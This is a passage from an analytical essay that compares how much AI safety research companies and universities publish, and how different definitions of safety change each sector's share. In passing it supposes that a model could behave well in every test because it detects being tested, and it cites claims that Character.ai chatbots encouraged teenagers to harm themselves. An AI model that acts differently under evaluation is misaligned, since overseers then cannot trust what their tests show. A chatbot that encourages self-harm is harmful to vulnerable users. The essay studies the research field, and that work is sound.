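| Deliberately created examples of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control | 0 | 0% |

"Enhancing human feedback" covers training a model on people's ratings of its answers, as well as methods for when people would struggle to judge the answers. In one such method, debate, two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments and a person decides which is right. In another, a model rates answers against written principles.

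Delaney and colleagues suggest reasons why companies would favour some of these topics. Training on feedback makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to damage the company's reputation by offending users. Interpretability could help companies comply with laws that require them to explain automated decisions. But Delaney and colleagues do not expect companies to become much more interested in safety by design, interactions between AI systems or deliberately created misalignment. A definition that gave these topics more weight would probably favour universities and nonprofits.

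Like the Almanac's percentages for companies, these figures do not show the companies' share of each topic. If universities had published 100 interpretability papers that met the same criteria, the companies' 19 would be 16% of the total. Delaney and colleagues think academics may be particularly well suited to interpretability, because it does not require the largest models and lends itself to publication.

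Strauss and colleagues say that their results broadly confirm those of Delaney and colleagues and of Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022). However, the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues counted support only part of the contrast between the sectors. Delaney and colleagues found that companies concentrate on a few topics, but because they did not count university papers, their data cannot show whether universities concentrate on different ones.

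The company figures are also uncertain. A reader of Delaney and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong checked the automatically labelled data for the subject he knew best. He reported that about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers were missing and two others were mislabelled. Delaney and colleagues replied that they had reviewed the automatic labels, which were not final, but reviewing labels would not restore missing papers. If DeepMind had written eight of the 19 interpretability papers and eight more were missing, interpretability's share would rise from 24% to 31%.

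### Papers under a narrower definition

With fractional counting, the universities in Strauss and colleagues' sample have 438 safety papers and the companies have 255, or 37% of the combined total. Excluding ethics and bias papers would close this gap only if it removed 183 more papers from the universities' count than from the companies'.

Leaving out ethics and bias would not put the companies ahead of the universities, even on assumptions that favour the companies. Strauss and colleagues' bar chart shows how many papers each institution has in each category, except where the number is below 10. The six largest numbers for the universities add up to 176. Even if all six were for ethics and bias, one for each university, and the companies had no papers on the subject, the universities would still have 262 papers left, compared with the companies' 255. The companies' share without ethics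 and bias is therefore at most about 49%.

The true share is probably well below that, since some of those six numbers must belong to other categories. If ethics and bias papers made up 20% of the universities' safety papers and 5% of the companies', excluding those papers would raise the companies' share from 37% to 41%.

Alignment and testing alone are harder to assess, because the chart's printed numbers cover only about three-quarters of the papers. The universities have about 1.7 times as many safety papers, so the companies would lead on these two topics only if they devoted a share of their safety papers to them more than 1.7 times as large as the universities' share. For example, if 40% of the universities' safety papers were on alignment or testing, more than 69% of the companies' would have to be.

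The universities would probably still lead under this definition, but by less. A 1.7-to-one difference in focus is large, and Google DeepMind, which publishes more safety papers than the other companies, spreads its work across several topics.

### Citations under a narrower definition

The companies already have about two-thirds of the citations to safety papers, roughly 20,000 to the universities' 9,000. Because ethics and bias accounts for more of the universities' citations than of the companies', excluding it from the definition of safety should increase the companies' lead.

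The companies would also lead if only alignment and testing counted. Anthropic's two largest categories total about 5,900 citations, and OpenAI's two largest total about 4,900. These categories are presumably alignment and testing, which Strauss and colleagues identify as the main source of the companies' lead. The combined total of about 10,800 citations is more than the chart shows for all six universities across every category. Including the missing citations to the InstructGPT paper would widen the gap.

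| Definition | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| All eight categories | Universities lead; companies have 37% | Companies lead with about two-thirds |
| Without ethics and bias | Universities lead; companies have at most 49% | Companies lead, probably by more |
| Alignment and testing alone | Universities probably lead | Companies lead |

A definition that excluded alignment and testing could have the opposite effect on citations. If we have identified the categories correctly, Anthropic would keep only about 800 of the citations shown on the chart and OpenAI about 600. The universities would lose citations too, but they might well end up with more than the companies.

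### A case in which the leader changes

Strauss and colleagues searched all generative AI papers for eight areas of risk and give totals for each group in those areas, so an exact calculation is possible.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | University citations | Company citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 880 | 1,239 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1,385 | 548 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 282 | 971 |
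| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1,737 | 1,748 |
| Disclosure and audits | 15 | 7 | 226 | 122 |
| Persuasion and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 198 | 581 |
| Commercial uses | 16 | 5 | 279 | 39 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 41 | 19 |
| **Sum** | 220 | 70 | 5,028 | 5,267 |

The companies are much more specialised here than their overall output suggests. They published 46% of the papers on accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, but only 13% of those on misinformation. Strauss and colleagues say that universities publish "3 or 5 times" as many papers as companies on misinformation and medicine, but the numbers in the table give ratios of about six to one or more.

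The next table shows the companies' share if we count all eight areas, leave out accuracy, or count accuracy alone.

| Areas counted | Companies' share of papers | Companies' share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 24% | 51% |
| All except accuracy | 19% | 48% |
| Accuracy alone | 46% | 77% |

The universities have more papers in every row. The companies lead on citations when all eight areas are counted, but the universities lead when accuracy is left out. The leader on citations therefore depends on whether hallucinations are considered a safety problem or a product quality problem.

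These margins are very small, and one well-cited paper could reverse either result. The sums may also count a few papers twice, since Strauss and colleagues give totals of 217 and 67 papers for the two groups. Many of the papers are not safety research even under the study's own broad definition, which includes 94% of the copyright papers but only 18% of the finance papers.

### How much academic work is relevant?

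Researchers building a corpus normally classify each paper as either safety research or not. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech (2020) instead tries to estimate how much academics in neighbouring fields contribute to safety. He argues that their contribution is at least comparable in size to effective altruism's.

One of the estimates he was responding to came from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which said in 2017 that fewer than 100 people were working on how to make AI safe. Leech's argument is roughly as follows:

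1. The safety community within effective altruism is small even compared with a single academic subfield.
2. Work that makes AI more capable overlaps with work on short-term safety.
3. Work on short-term safety overlaps with work on long-term safety.
4. AI safety is therefore less neglected than such estimates imply.

He adds that academia may eventually do far more safety research than effective altruism does, if current trends continue.

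Steps 2 and 3 do not show that work on capabilities helps with long-term safety. Of 60 papers on short-term safety, for example, 30 might also improve capabilities and 20 might also help with long-term safety, with no paper doing both. The conclusion still holds if some academic work on short-term safety also helps with long-term safety and the academic fields are large.

Small differences in how relevant this work is judged to be can change the estimate a lot. In a hypothetical example, if 10,000 academics worked in neighbouring fields and 2% of their work was relevant, they would contribute as much as 200 full-time safety researchers, twice the 80,000 Hours figure. At 0.5%, they would contribute as much as 50. Leech is confident that academics make a notable contribution, but he is not confident in his particular estimates.

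The same idea can be applied to a sector's share. If topic i has Nᵢ papers and relevance rᵢ, between 0 and 1, the sector's share is

S = (r₁N₁s₁ + … + rₖNₖsₖ) / (r₁N₁ + … + rₖNₖ)

A broad definition sets r to 1 for every topic, and a narrow definition sets it to 0 for some of them. Intermediate values are probably more realistic, but Leech says he does not know how to estimate the relevance of each academic subfield.

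Some readers doubted that headcounts of researchers were a good guide to their contributions. One said he would much rather have the safety work the effective altruism community had produced over the previous ten years than everyone else's. A count of papers cannot confirm or refute that judgement about the value of the research. Leech had not tried to estimate differences in quality. He also noted that an additional academic might advance AI capabilities more than alignment, so drawing more academics into the field could do harm even if some of their work were relevant.

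A reader of Riedel and Deibel's database gave another example of uneven treatment. The database left out two papers from the research group of Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, that present ways to verify that small changes to an input will not change a classifier's answer. It included a comparable paper the reader had co-written, and he saw no reason to treat the three differently.

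This inconsistency can arise when inclusion depends on why researchers did the work. Academic papers often explain their methods clearly without mentioning any long-term concern. Judging papers by their technical content would avoid guessing at motives and would probably increase the universities' share, but someone would still have to decide which content is relevant to which risks.

### The case for a broad definition

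Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh base their case for a broad definition on the range of existing safety research. Strauss and colleagues argue for one because tests before a model's release cannot show how safe it will be in use.

A model's answers depend heavily on the prompt, the context and the software around it. When another company builds a product on a developer's model, the product may lack the safeguards in the developer's own app. Strauss and colleagues say there is little or no published research on how widely outside companies add such safeguards or how well they work. They also cite lawsuits over harms, including claims that Character.ai's chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

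If safety means preventing harm, it would be odd to leave out research on harms already occurring. A definition based on the topics companies favour could also hide gaps in their research. Companies have the best data on how people use their models, but publishing evidence of harm could expose them to lawsuits and bad publicity. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers, and 6% of the universities', concerned the eight areas of risk in the table above.

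This is a good argument for studying AI products, but counts of papers cannot show why companies neglect the subject. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to commercial pressure and to concern about existential risk. Both explanations are plausible, but the figure is only slightly higher for universities, which do not sell chatbots. Academics might publish little on these risks because they lack access to data, as Strauss and colleagues suggest.

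Extending the definition to research on released models might not change the sectors' shares much. Strauss and colleagues had two language models estimate how many testing and evaluation papers dealt substantively with AI in real use. The estimates ranged from 15% to 35% and were similar for companies and universities. Both models left many papers unclassified, so these figures are rough. But if the proportions really are similar, counting only the tests of released models would shrink the category without favouring either sector.

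### The case for a narrow definition

People who want to reduce one kind of risk need to know how much research addresses that risk. Delaney and colleagues chose their narrower definition partly to help funders avoid paying for work that companies are likely to do anyway. A funder worried about loss of control would learn little from the Research Almanac's total of some 56,000 safety articles. The conference tracker found only 9 papers on control, and counting them together with thousands of papers on fairness and image classifiers could make control seem well covered.

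Some risks may also require different methods. If a model behaves well in every test because it can tell that it is being tested, research that makes its ordinary answers more accurate would not reveal the problem. Leech defined alignment as safe behaviour but acknowledged that this definition was contested, since safety might require guarantees about a system's internal motivations. If it does, much of the academic work he counted would be less relevant.

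A narrow definition also makes changes over time easier to interpret. Under a broad definition, a fall in the companies' share could mean they had cut back on alignment, or that universities had published more on fairness. Publishing separate figures for each topic would solve this problem without excluding anything and let readers apply their own definition.

A narrow definition may or may not favour companies, depending on whether it is based on a paper's subject or on what the research adds to work that would have happened anyway. A definition based on subject would include the 31 company papers on human feedback, which is clearly part of alignment. But Delaney and colleagues note that training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique, also makes models more useful, and that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research.

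Riedel and Deibel exclude work that researchers would have done anyway. This rule, if applied strictly to companies, could remove many papers on human feedback, because a company has commercial reasons to make its chatbot follow instructions. Removing all 31 human feedback papers from Delaney and colleagues' count would reduce it from 80 to 49.
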